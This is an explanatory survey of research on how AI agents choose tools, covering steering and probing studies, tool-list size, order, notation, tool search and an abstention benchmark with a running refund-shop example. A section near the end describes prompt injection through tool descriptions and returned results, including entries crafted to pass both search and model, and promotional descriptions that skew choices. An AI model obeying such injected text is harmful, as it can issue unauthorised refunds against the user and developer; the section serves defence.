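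The method also works less well in more realistic settings. As the list grew from 15 tools to 150, the success rate fell from 63–75% to 20–25% in the three models tested. With airline, retail and web-service tools taken from existing benchmarks, steering reached the target tool on 31–53% of newly worded requests, while a random push of the same size did so on less than 2%.

### Where in the network the choice forms

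Steering at the last layer might only raise the output score of the target's name. To test this, Wu and colleagues built a second direction that only raises that score, and applied both directions in the middle layers of three models. The steering direction switched 51–140 of the 210 pairs, while the score-raising direction switched 2–63. Steering in the middle layers also still worked after they removed the part of the steering direction that lines up with the name's output score.

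In another test, the researchers copied part of one request's hidden state into that of a request that needed a different tool. Copying only the part along the steering direction had 30–84% of the effect of copying the whole difference. Some of the choice is therefore in place before the last layer. In Gemma 3 4B, the parts with the largest individual effects were two attention heads in the middle of the network. Attention heads are separate units within a layer that each compute their own attention weights.

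Successfully steering a model's choice doesn't prove that the choice can be read from its hidden state. *Steerable but Not Decodable* tested 12 tasks on six models and found that steering often worked at layers where projecting the hidden state onto the vocabulary could not recover the answer.

### Reading the choice, or reading the request?

Tool vectors can also predict which tool a request needs. The table compares these predictions with the tool names that models wrote, on 150 to 300 BFCL requests per row. Base models have had only their initial training on text, and instruction-tuned models have also learned to follow requests.

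| Model | Writes the right tool name | Tool vectors find it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 3% | 75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 10% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 92% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 90% | 53% |
| Small text encoder, request only | – | 81% |

The first two rows are weak evidence that a base model contains the right answer but fails to write it, because the encoder in the last row identified the tool about as well. The encoder is a small program that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and it had no access to the tool list or to anything inside the language models. The wording of "Where is my parcel?" is enough to indicate an order lookup, so a hidden state that represents the sentence will indicate it too, whether or not the model has chosen a tool. Wu and colleagues draw the same conclusion about this benchmark.

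They then designed a test that a method can't pass by reading only the request. They gave models 995 requests with ten similar tools each, listed the tools in two different orders, and looked at the requests where the model's answer changed with the order. The request was identical both times, so such a method would match either answer equally often. In Gemma 3 4B, the prediction from the hidden state matched the answer given under the same order 172 times and the answer under the other order 75 times. The counts were 76 and 76 in Qwen 3 4B, and 92 and 80 in Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen 3 4B passed only at a different reading point, which the researchers tried after seeing these results. This is decent evidence that the hidden state in Gemma 3 4B reflects the model's own choice, but there is much less evidence for the other two models.

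### A weak warning of wrong calls

When a request lies almost equally close to two tool vectors, the model may be about to make a mistake. Wu and colleagues tested whether the gap between the two highest similarities predicts mistakes, and scored it by AUROC. AUROC is the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen wrong call as riskier than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On BFCL, the gap scored 0.74 to 0.79 in three models.

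Those figures overstate what the hidden state contributes. Each model made only 10 to 19 errors, nearly all on tool lists where at least two tools had example requests to build vectors from. Predicting errors from this list type alone, without the model, gives an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75. Within those lists, the gap scored 0.51 to 0.63, close to guessing. Comparing the model's output scores for the complete candidate names worked better, at 0.84 to 0.89, but takes more computation.

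The predictions were no better than the model's own choices. Overriding the calls that had the smallest gaps lowered accuracy in every model. On 20 airline customer-service tasks, the effect of replacing the model's calls with the predicted tool ranged from a 30-point drop in success rate to a 5-point gain across five models.

### Attention to the right tool

In *Looking Is Not Picking*, Chen (2026) tested a common explanation for wrong calls, that the prompt is crowded and the model overlooks the right definition. Chen measured how much attention Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B paid to each tool's definition on the same 300 BFCL requests, each with several functions to choose from. Chen computed the probability of each candidate name and took the most probable one as the model's choice, rather than having the model write a call. That name was correct 78.0% of the time, leaving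 198 failures across the three models.

At the last token before the answer, the correct tool's definition received more attention than any other definition in 80% of those failures, compared with 21% expected by chance. It received less attention than the wrongly chosen tool's definition in only 10% of failures. Overlooking the correct definition therefore can't explain most of these mistakes.

Next, Chen compared ways of repairing the failures. Moving the correct tool's definition within the prompt, or including it twice, repaired at most 23% of them. Interventions inside the model repaired 59–91%. The most effective one increased attention to the correct definition, which repaired 90.9% of the failures but made 2.7% of the previously correct choices wrong. Raising the output score of the correct tool's name repaired 59.1% without making any correct choices wrong.

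All of these interventions required knowing the correct tool in advance, so a shop couldn't use them to repair its agent. If it already knew that `issue_refund` was the right call, it could make the call without the model. The high repair rate still suggests that the necessary information was present and that something later in the process gave it too little influence. If the model couldn't connect "Pays money back to the customer" with the customer's complaint, extra attention to that definition should have achieved little.

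Chen concludes that the failure is "at the decision readout", the step where the model turns its internal state into a tool's name. The experiments don't locate it that precisely. The attention boost acted on every layer, not just the last ones. Chen added 8 to the relevant attention scores, which multiplies a definition's weight almost 3,000-fold before the model rescales the weights. Boosting a wrong tool also made models choose it. The repairs therefore show that attention can control the choice, but not that a fault at the final step caused the original mistake.

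Chen also argues that two interventions, the attention boost and a steering vector, repaired largely the same failures. Of the failures that at least one of them fixed, both fixed 86.5%. However, the two were about equally effective, and if each had fixed a random 91% of the failures, the overlap would still have been about 83%.

### A selector without the answer key

Chen also built a version that doesn't need to know the right tool. It takes the three most probable names and picks the one whose definition receives the most attention, but it overrides the model only when the two leading names are close in probability. Chen tested it on the benchmarks BFCL and Seal-Tools. For complete calls, which must also have the right arguments, Chen applied its pick to every request and compared the results with those of models that wrote their calls freely.

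| Test | Without the selector | With the selector |
|---|---|---|
| Right name by candidate scoring, BFCL | 78.0% | 89.9% |
| Right name by candidate scoring, Seal-Tools | 75.9% | 90.7% |
| Complete call correct, name forced on the model, BFCL | 57.2% | 38.9% |
| Complete call correct, name given as a hint, BFCL | 57.2% | 59.0% |

The gains in the first two rows are large and appeared in every model. But when the same models wrote their BFCL calls freely, they gave the right tool name 92.9% of the time, more often than the selector did. Many of the errors the selector corrected therefore came from the scoring method. Most of the 198 failures behind the attention result would probably also have been avoided if the models had written their own calls.

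Forcing a tool name on the model interrupted its usual format, and the resulting loss of correct arguments outweighed the gain from better names. Offering the name as a hint avoided this, but the gain of 1.8 points is within the margin of error. In a multi-step airline test, the selector lowered accuracy by 27 points, which Chen describes as an open problem.

### Does the model "know" the right tool?

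Chen credits the idea of a fault at the final step to Wu and colleagues and to *ASA* (2026). *ASA* describes tool calling as a switch that a small disturbance can flip even when the model still represents the intent internally. Wu and colleagues' revision of December 2026 concludes more cautiously that tool vectors capture "part of the tool choice before the final layer", and it leaves open how the model computes its preference. That conclusion fits poorly with the idea that the model settles on the right tool and loses it at the last moment.

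Wrong calls provide a more direct test. If the model had the right tool in its hidden state but failed to act on it, the tool vectors should point to the right tool even when the call is wrong. In most of Gemma 3 4B's errors, however, the hidden state already contained the mistake. The tool vectors pointed to the wrongly called tool in 156 of 274 errors, while the request-only encoder identified that tool in 73.

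In *MemTR*, Duan, Jiang and colleagues link failed calls to uncertainty that persists into the late layers and concentrates on tool names and argument values. This looks more like failing to settle between candidates than finding the answer and then losing it. Chen's attention result is also compatible with this explanation, since a definition can attract attention because it is relevant to the request or because the model is still comparing it with a rival. For the choice between tools, the evidence supports the claim that the necessary information was available, but not that the model knew which tool to choose.

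### Whether a tool is needed at all

The claim is better supported for the earlier decision of whether to call a tool at all. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces When2Tool, a benchmark in which every task comes with a suitable tool but only some tasks require it. For example, a model can work out 20 + 20 or name the capital of France on its own, but it needs a tool to multiply two trillion-scale numbers or give a fact about an invented country.

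By default, the models called tools too often. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling models that tools were expensive reduced calls on easy tasks, but also on hard tasks, where the calls were needed. When asked to reason first about whether they needed a tool, the two Llama models wrote that they would call one and then produced no valid call. Accuracy in Llama-3.1-8B fell from 79.5% to 31.2%.

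Sun and colleagues tested whether a model's hidden state distinguished tasks that needed a tool from tasks that didn't. They made each model answer without tools and labelled a task as needing one if the model failed. They then trained a linear probe to predict this label from the hidden state before the model had written anything. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. On 2,250 new tasks, the probes scored an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

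They also used the probe to choose the model's opening sentence, either "I can solve this directly without using a tool" or one saying that it needs a tool. On average, this reduced tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 points, though Llama-3.1-8B lost almost ten points. At a similar number of calls, using the probe gave better accuracy than asking the model whether it could solve the problem without a tool.

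A probe could succeed without detecting anything like self-knowledge. For example, it might detect long numbers, which make a sum hard for every model. Sun and colleagues tested this by training another probe only to separate easy tasks from hard ones. At a matched number of calls, this probe reached 82.2% accuracy, compared with 84.8% for the original. They accept that this doesn't rule out surface cues. When they applied the original probe to ordinary factual questions from six other datasets, its AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.80.

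In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness on factual questions. They counted a tool as necessary if a model failed at least once in ten attempts without it. By this standard, four small models made the wrong decision on 26.5–54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8–41.8% of factual questions. Some of these wrong decisions are harmless. Most of Qwen3-8B's errors on arithmetic were calculator calls for problems it could solve unaided, and many users would prefer an extra call to a small risk of a wrong answer.

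Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to predict whether a tool was necessary and another to predict whether the model would call it. The first probe was fairly accurate for arithmetic but less so for factual questions, whose difficulty is hard to judge from their wording. The second was accurate for both. At the last token, in the late layers, the two probes pointed in almost unrelated directions. In most of the model's wrong decisions, the first probe was right about whether a tool was needed, but the model did the opposite. Cheng and colleagues call this a "knowing-doing gap", and a follow-up on Llama-3.1-70B found the same pattern.

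The evidence for the "doing" half is causal. Pushing the hidden state along the call direction reversed 66–100% of the wrong decisions, depending on the model and task. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* likewise increased and decreased tool use in five open models. The evidence for the "knowing" half is only correlational, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. Their probe shows that the model contains information about whether a tool is needed, but not that it uses this information as a judgement about its own abilities. When they asked the models directly whether a tool was necessary, the answers were a poor match for the real need, and Llama-3.1-8B answered no to every factual question.

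Still, when Cheng and colleagues used the need probe to force or block tool calls on new problems, Qwen3-8B's wrong decisions fell from 41.6% to 9.4% in arithmetic and from 30.5% to 19.9% on factual questions. These models evidently could make better decisions using the information in their hidden states, at least where difficulty is visible in the problem itself.

### What small open models leave unknown

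The models in these studies have between 270 million and 70 billion parameters, and most belong to the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families of 2024 and 2025. The strongest commercial models are closed, so only the companies that make them can test whether their hidden states separate tools in the same way, or whether attention favours the right tool when the model chooses the wrong one.

The test conditions also differ from how commercial agents usually work. Wu and colleagues wrote the opening of the call themselves, and Chen switched off reasoning in Qwen3-8B. A model that reasons at length before a call may choose its tool during that reasoning, and the choice would then be mostly settled before the model reaches the token that precedes the tool's name.

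The experiments also don't include requests with missing information, so they don't show whether a model that issues a refund with an invented order number has any internal sign that the request didn't include one.

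## How do the number, wording and authorship of tools affect the choice?

Every developer decides which tools to give a model, though few can change the model itself. The shop's refund agent has three tools. If the shop also connects its email, delivery and accounting services, the agent may have hundreds, most of them written by other companies. Researchers have found that changing the list of tools affects which one a model calls, even when the requests stay the same.

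### Longer lists and similar tools

In *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 67.7% with 15 tools to 50.8% with 120. The loss was smaller in *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office work, where the average accuracy of four models that saw every definition fell by 5.1 points when the pool grew from 158 tools to 898. Patel and colleagues found almost no effect when they showed models 128 definitions instead of only the relevant ones. Accuracy on JSON calls fell by an average of 2.3 points, less than one of the 31 requests in each condition.

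Patel and colleagues' extra tools came from unrelated fields, which may explain part of the difference. *Mem2ActBench* (2026) compared unrelated and similar tools directly. The model chose correctly 94.5% of the time when it had only the right tool, 93.5% when four random tools were added, and 69.8% when the four most similar tools were added. Its arguments were also worse with similar tools, even when it had picked the right one. For the shop, a weather tool would be a fairly harmless addition, but `reverse_payment` might cause more errors.

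*EarthVerse* (2026), which tests agents on questions about the Earth and natural hazards, also found that agents scored 9.8 points lower with 170 tools than with six general ones. The score didn't fall steadily as the number of tools grew, however. *EarthVerse* attributes the loss to tools that offer nearly the same analysis but make different assumptions, for example about units.

Longer lists can also lead to needless calls. In *OverAct* (2026), excess calls increased as the list grew from 4 tools to 24, then levelled off. Most of the tools in the longest lists were irrelevant to the request. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) found the opposite mistake, with the share of requests that led to no tool call rising from 8% to 19%. In the same paper, the definitions of 120 networking tools took up more than 166,000 tokens in Qwen3-Max, and one call took over 100 seconds.

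According to Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, Claude's choices get worse beyond 30 to 50 tools, but the company gives no data for this threshold. The experiments don't suggest a single number, since four similar tools did more damage in *Mem2ActBench* than over a hundred unrelated ones did in Patel and colleagues' test.

### Order and notation

When two tools are identical, models call the one listed first far more often. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models with two copies of the same tool, both with the same description. GPT-4.1 correctly called the first copy in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%, and in nearly all the cases where it called the second, it also called the first. Qwen2.5-7B never correctly called the second copy.

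Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, studied the more common situation in which several companies offer the same service. They built ten groups of five interchangeable tools, for tasks such as weather forecasts and translation, and ran each request five times so that every tool came first once. They measured a model's reliance on position as the share of its calls that would have to move for every position to be chosen equally often. With five tools, this share can be at most 80%. Among the seven models, it ranged from 16.8% for Qwen3-235B to 50.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Models relied on position most when they had no clear favourite among the companies.

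A developer can cancel this bias by shuffling the list for each request. Shuffling divides the calls more fairly between suppliers, but it doesn't help the model recognise the better tool. It can also cost more, because a new order changes the start of the prompt, and providers charge less for a start they have already processed. Microsoft's *Tool search* puts that discount at roughly 90%.

The notation of tool definitions also matters. JSON spends many tokens on repeated quotation marks, brackets and field names. In *Notation Matters*, Kutschka and Geiger (2026) tested two compact alternatives on four benchmarks with five open-model configurations. TOON replaces most of the punctuation with indentation and tables, while TRON defines a repeated structure once and then refers to it. When only the definitions and results were in TRON, it saved up to 27% of tokens, and its effect on a model's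 average accuracy ranged from a 3-point gain to a 14-point loss. The largest saving and the largest loss both occurred in Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched off.

Results for the same model could also differ between benchmarks. Under TOON, Mistral-Small-24B fell from 89% to 53% on one part of BFCL but gained 13 points on a benchmark of MCP tools. When the models also had to write their calls in the compact notation, parsing errors forced extra attempts, and Qwen3-32B used more tokens than with JSON. A developer would have to test a new notation on their own model and tasks before relying on the token savings.

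### How tool search works

A more common way to save tokens is to leave most definitions out. The harness can search the catalogue with the user's request and send the model only the best matches. Alternatively, the model can search for tools while it works. Anthropic's version of this works as follows:

1. The developer sends Anthropic every definition but marks most of them as deferred. The model's context contains only a search tool and the tools that are not deferred.
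2. When the model needs something else, it writes a search, either as a pattern of characters or as a query in ordinary language.
3. Anthropic's server compares the search with the names, descriptions, argument names and argument descriptions of all the tools. For ordinary language it uses BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. It returns up to five tools unless the model asks for a different limit.
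4. The server adds the full definitions of those tools to the conversation, and the model can call one of them.

Suppose the shop defers `issue_refund` and the model searches for the pattern `reimburs`. The tool's definition doesn't contain that pattern, so the server returns an empty list, not an error. The model can try another word or tell the customer that it can't issue refunds. If the catalogue also contains `reimburse_courier`, the search returns only that tool, and the model might pay the courier. In the trajectory this looks like a bad choice between tools, even though the search never returned `issue_refund`.

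An agent can also fail to search for a tool it needs. *SING* (2026) gives an example in which the user asks for the phase of the moon on the day the author of *The Haunting of Hill House* died, but in the year the book came out. The agent looked for moon-phase tools and a general Wikipedia search tool, but not for a biography tool, which it needed to find the date of death.

Many coding agents now defer loading some of their tools. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), Claude Code loads only a core set of its 43 tools at the start, and Hermes switches to search when the tool definitions would fill more than a tenth of the context window. Anthropic has made search the default in its Agent SDK. When the SDK summarises a long conversation, it may drop tools the model had already found, so the model has to search for them again. A search tool is of little use if the full list stays visible.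 In *GatewayBench* (2026), an agent running GPT-5.1 could see every tool and used search in only one of 1,800 runs.

### What search saves and what it misses

Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* describes a set-up with 58 tools from five services, whose definitions take up about 55,000 tokens before the user writes anything. Anthropic reports that tool search reduces token use by 85%. In its internal tests, search also raised Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 49% to 74% and Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. Anthropic doesn't state how many tools these tests used. Opus 4.5, the newer model, gained much less, so the figures may overstate the benefit for models released since.

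Outside tests have mostly measured whether a single search returns the right tool, a step that comes before the agent chooses. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) searched a small catalogue using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Arcade, a tool vendor, tried Anthropic's search on 25 tasks. Ng, in *Your agent can't find the tool it needs*, rebuilt the BM25 version of that search from Anthropic's documentation and ran 1,100 queries from the public benchmark ToolRet.

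| Test | Search method | Tools in catalogue | Right tool returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Semantic Tool Discovery* | Embeddings, top 3 | 121 | 97.1% |
| Ng | BM25, top 5 | 100 | 93% |
| Ng | BM25, top 5 | 1,000 | 80% |
| Arcade | Anthropic's BM25 | 4,027 | 64% |
| Arcade | Anthropic's patterns | 4,027 | 56% |
| Ng | BM25, top 5 | 10,000 | 57% |
| Ng | Embeddings (BGE-large), top 5 | 10,000 | 72% |

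Similar tools make search less accurate, just as they do the model's own choice. In a catalogue of 1,000 tools, Ng's BM25 search found the right one 79% of the time among random tools and 52% among near-duplicates. The best embedding search fell from 91% to 65%.

Stacklok reports the worst result for Anthropic's search. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the right tool 34% of the time with that search and 94% of the time with Stacklok's own product. Because Stacklok sells that product, its comparison needs independent confirmation. But Stacklok's explanation, that Anthropic's search returned the right tool in only 48% of cases and the model couldn't choose a tool it hadn't seen, fits the other results.

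None of these figures is an agent's overall failure rate, because an agent can search again. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), agents used a simple keyword search to find tools in a catalogue of 511. Claude Opus 4.5 searched about six times per task and found 87.9% of the tools in the reference solution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found almost as many, 86.9%, but completed only 33.7% of the tasks, compared with 48.8% for Opus. At this catalogue size, the difference between the two models came from what they did after finding the tools. Some of the searches Ng counted as misses may also have returned a different tool that would have worked, because ToolRet marks only certain tools as correct.

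Letting an agent recover when a filter drops the right tool can matter as much as making the filter more accurate. In *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), the definitions of all 2,000 tools in the catalogue overflowed the model's context, and a filter kept the right tool only 44% of the time. Success rose from 40% to 90% after the harness was changed to let the agent retry through code with access to the full catalogue and to cap further attempts, though the test had only ten tasks.

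Tool search improved accuracy for Anthropic, but it does not always do so. Microsoft's search also saved over 97% of tokens with 1,000 tools, but accuracy stayed about 4% below that of a model with the full catalogue, even after the company improved the searchable text. *OfficePrism* found a modest advantage for search as the pool of tools grew. Accuracy fell by 3.1 points with search and by 5.1 points with the full list. Tokens per task rose from 206,000 to 237,000 with search and from 294,000 to 1,144,000 with the full list. The token savings are well established, but whether search improves the choice depends on how well it finds tools and how badly the full list distracts the model.

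### The 99% success paradox

A search can leave out the right tool, whereas a full list always contains it. Repantis, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The 99% Success Paradox*, argue that this perfect record is worthless as a measure of selection, because a random list of the same length would do just as well. They propose a measure called bits over random:

```
bits        = log2(P_observed / P_random)
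P_random    = 1 − C(N − R, K) / C(N, K)
```

`N` is the number of tools in the catalogue, `R` the number relevant to the task and `K` the number shown to the model. `C(N, K)` counts the ways to pick `K` tools from `N`, so `P_random` is the chance that a random list contains at least one relevant tool. Each additional bit doubles the search's success rate relative to chance, and zero bits means the search does no better than chance.

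Repantis and colleagues apply the formula to Anthropic's set-up of 58 tools and assume that four are relevant. Even a perfect search can't score above these limits:

| Tools shown | Chance that a random list contains a relevant tool | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31% | 1.7 bits |
| 20 | 83% | 0.28 bits |
| 58 | 100% | 0 bits |

The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that the model will choose badly from 58 tools. Any complete list scores zero, including the shop's list of three. In the test of Qwen2.5-7B, complete lists of 15 and 120 tools would both score zero, though accuracy differed by 17 points. The measure also ignores similarity, which had a large effect in *Mem2ActBench*. And it counts a list as successful if it contains any one relevant tool, so a list with only `check_policy` or only `issue_refund` would pass, although the refund agent needs both.

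Repantis and colleagues tested a language model on documents rather than tools. Its accuracy in sorting texts by topic was 10 to 16 points lower with 100 retrieved documents than with 10. This supports the view that irrelevant material distracts models, though each condition had only 50 questions.

Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct test in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*. They pooled 370 BFCL functions, ranked them with BM25 for each of 120 requests, and required Claude Sonnet 4.6 to choose exactly one of the top-ranked functions. They compared fixed-length lists with adaptive ones. For the adaptive lists, a small program trained with the measure as its reward set the length for each request. The last column applies the formula to their results.

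| List | Right tool in the list | Right choice when it was there | Right choice overall | Bits over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 tool | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% | 7.9 |
| Adaptive, 2.2 tools on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% | 7.0 |
| Always 5 tools | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% | 6.0 |

The score ranks the three methods in the reverse order of their overall success. It does follow the accuracy of choices when the right tool was present, but that comparison favours short lists, because they contain the right tool mainly for easy requests and a list of one tool leaves the model no choice. On the 23 requests where the right tool ranked second to fifth, Sonnet picked it 60.9% of the time from five tools. With adaptive lists, the right tool was present for only 62.3% of these requests, and Sonnet picked it 76.8% of the time when it was present, or about 48% overall.

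The measure therefore describes how selective a list is, and a developer can use it to spot a search that returns most of the catalogue. It doesn't predict how often the agent will make a mistake.

### Descriptions that promote a tool

Whoever writes a tool's description may want the model to choose that tool over a competitor's. Faghih and colleagues tested how much editing the description can help. They gave each model two copies of a BFCL function, edited the description of one, and ran every test with the copies in both orders to cancel the effect of position.

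Adding a sentence that praised a tool and urged the model to use it greatly increased the tool's use. GPT-4.1 correctly called the edited copy in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 66.9% and 8.5%. When several edits were combined, both models used the edited tool more than 11 times as often as the original. Across ten models, the added sentence alone worked better against unedited tools than the combination did. Models used the tool with that sentence in 81.8% of cases and the unedited tool in 7.3%.

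Subtler claims affected some models more than others. When a function's description included a claim that it was actively maintained, GPT-4.1 used it over four times as often as the original, while Qwen2.5-7B used it less than twice as often. Mentioning a well-known company or person raised GPT-4.1's use by 9–44% but hardly affected Qwen2.5-7B's. Among newer models, GPT-5.2 used Anand and Chattaraj's decoy tools far more than Claude Opus 4.8 did.

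These edits barely changed how often the models completed a request, because both copies of the tool did the same thing. The user is worse off when the promoted tool is slower, costs more or shares data that the other would have kept private.

Blankenstein and colleagues found that companies can gain an advantage without such effort. Models chose a tool more often when its description was closer to the wording of the request. But this and six other features together explained less than 40% of the variation in how often models chose each tool. When the researchers scrambled only the description of the most popular tool in each group, about 42% of Gemini's calls moved to a different tool. Scrambling names had smaller and less consistent effects.

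Training data can also create a preference for a tool. Blankenstein and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further on about 3.5 million tokens of material about one language-detection service, and the service's share of calls rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. A company with documentation all over the web might have a similar advantage, which a developer couldn't see in the tool list.

As a remedy, Blankenstein and colleagues had a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, pick out the suitable tools and then chose one of them at random. Of the tools the filter picked, 99.6% were suitable, though it missed 11% of the suitable ones. The random choice spread GPT-4.1 mini's calls much more evenly across the tools. This is a good solution if the tools are interchangeable, but a shop that knows one courier is cheaper would do better to write a preference for it into the harness.

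### Hostile text in descriptions and results

An attacker can exploit the same weakness. The model reads tool descriptions and results alongside the developer's instructions and can treat a stranger's text as one of them, a problem known as prompt injection. An attacker can write a description that attracts calls to their own tool, or one meant to change how the model uses a different tool, so that the harmful call goes to a tool the shop trusts.

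A tool can return hostile text even when its developer is honest and it works correctly. If customers can write delivery notes, `look_up_order` might return a note that someone wrote to influence the agent. The model may then request a refund that the policy doesn't allow.

Tool search makes an attack harder, because the search must return the attacker's tool before the model can choose it. Shi and colleagues (2025), whose work Blankenstein and colleagues summarise, got past both steps by writing one part of a tool's entry for the search and another for the model. They report high success rates even against defences. The notation can also help an attacker. Kutschka and Geiger describe Alshaer's finding that TOON's lack of explicit delimiters can let an attacker's text pass for part of a tool's schema. As a defence, Alshaer proposes putting clear boundary markers around untrusted text.

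The filter from *BiasBusters* offers only partial protection. If a hostile tool passes as one of five suitable ones, random choice limits it to about a fifth of the calls, compared with the 78.3% a tool got from GPT-4.1 after one promotional sentence was added to its description. But the filter is itself a language model that reads the descriptions, so an attacker can target it too. Checks in the harness don't have this weakness. The shop can connect only to servers it trusts, replace other companies' descriptions with its own, and refuse any refund above the amount in its order database.

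### Names, overlap and list length in practice

A tool's author can often help most by describing the tool in the words that users would choose. Microsoft found that its search failed on descriptions that used generic terms such as "get" or "manage", or that explained how a tool worked instead of what people wanted from it. Its system lets developers add search terms that the model never sees, such as "dashboard" and "reporting" for a tool named `execute_query`. Such tuning improved the search's hit rate by about 56% and the agent's accuracy by about 55%. The shop could likewise add "reimburse" and "compensation" to `issue_refund`.

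Names seem to matter more for search than for the model's final choice. Anthropic advises a prefix for each service, such as `github_` or `slack_`, so that one search finds the whole group. It also reports that wrong choices are especially common with pairs such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. A prefix doesn't separate those two, so developers have to explain in the descriptions when to use each one. If two tools do the same job, merging them removes the problem. For complicated arguments, Anthropic recommends sample calls, which raised accuracy from 72% to 90% in its internal tests.

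Both companies consider search worthwhile for about ten or more tools, and both advise keeping the most frequently used tools always in view. Rarely used tools can also be worth keeping in view. Microsoft points out that an agent may rarely need a tool for recovering a failed deployment, but finding it then matters a great deal. The shop's agent might check the refund policy in only a small share of its conversations, but a search that misses `check_policy` could do far more harm than using a few hundred tokens to keep its definition in view.

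## Do agents know when to ask or decline instead of acting?

Suppose a customer asks the shop for a refund for headphones, and `look_up_order` returns two headphone orders. The agent could refund the more recent one, which is probably right, or ask which order the customer means. A wrong guess costs the shop money, but asking wastes the customer's time if the agent would have guessed correctly.

### The ask-or-act rule

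Decision theory offers a simple rule for this choice:

```
ask if   p × cost of a wrong action  >  cost of asking
```

If a question costs the shop $2 in delay and annoyance and a wrong refund costs $200, the agent should ask whenever `p`, the probability that acting would be a mistake, is above 2/200, or 1%. At exactly 1% risk, acting without asking on 1,000 refunds would cause about ten wrong refunds and cost $2,000, the same as asking 1,000 questions. An agent that is 98% sure should therefore still ask. If a wrong refund cost only $10, the threshold would be 20%, and the same agent should go ahead.

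The rule assumes that an answer removes the error. If the customer could resolve the question only half the time, asking would prevent half the mistakes and the threshold would double to 2%. The rule also leaves out other options. The agent can often make a read-only call before asking anyone, for instance to see which parcel the courier lost. Sometimes it should decline because no answer would make the action possible or right.

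Some harms are hard to put a monetary value on, such as sending a medical record to a stranger. The shop can't undo that disclosure, though it may recover a wrong refund. An average loss also understates the risk when one mistake could bankrupt a small company.

The agent also has to estimate `p`, and its estimate may be badly calibrated, meaning its stated confidence doesn't match how often it is right. If it puts the risk at 0.5% when it is really 5%, it won't ask, and the shop will lose an average of $10 per refund to avoid spending $2 on a question. Researchers mostly avoid this difficulty by giving an agent a good reason to stop and seeing whether it does.

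### Two tasks that differ in one detail

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 263 pairs of tasks. In one task of each pair, the agent has everything it needs and should act. The other task differs by a single change to the request, the data or the tools, which means the agent should abstain by declining or asking. In the shop, one customer might write "Refund order 8841", while the other writes "Refund my order" and has several orders on file.

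The changes fall into eight scenarios. The agent can recognise the first five from the request and the tool list, but it discovers the last three only by using its tools. The right-hand column shows paired accuracy, the share of pairs where a model handled both tasks correctly, averaged across all 17 models.

| Scenario | Example in the shop | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing parameter | The customer doesn't say which order to refund | 51% |
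| Ambiguous action | "Sort out my order" could mean a refund or a replacement | 39% |
| Conflicting constraints | The customer wants all $64 back in a refund of under $50 | 33% |
| High stakes, no justification | Someone asks for a refund of every order placed last year | 36% |
| Insufficient tools | The agent has no tool that can pay money | 67% |
| Tool failure | `issue_refund` always returns an error and nothing can replace it | 56% |
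| Conflicting evidence | The order record says "lost" and the courier's says "delivered" | 28% |
| Emergent risk | The lookup reveals that the card was reported stolen | 55% |

Agents did best when a tool was missing or broken and worst when two sources disagreed, even though they had access to both. Whether the problem was visible at the start made no consistent difference.

About half the pairs ask for a change, such as sending an email or deleting a file. To score these, a program checks the record of tool calls for commit actions, and GPT-5.4 judges whether the final reply declines or asks a question. To pass the task that calls for abstention, the agent must make no commit action and must say it is declining or ask a question. The other pairs ask only for information, so GPT-5.4's judgment of the reply decides the result.

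An agent that always acts fails every task where it should abstain, so it never passes both tasks in a pair and its paired accuracy is zero. An agent that always refuses also scores zero. An agent that acts at random with probability `a` passes both tasks with probability `a × (1 − a)`, which is at most 25%. To score higher, an agent has to notice the difference between the two tasks.

### Results for 17 models

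Liu and colleagues ran the models in four harnesses: the agent kits from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and OpenClaw for the models with downloadable weights. The table shows eight of the models and the average of all 17.

| Model | Correct when it should act | Correct when it should abstain | Paired accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
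| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.1% | 66.4% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.4% | 61.1% | 52.5% |
| GLM-5 | 82.5% | 61.8% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87.0% | 42.8% | 36.9% |
| GPT-4o | 82.1% | 44.2% | 33.0% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

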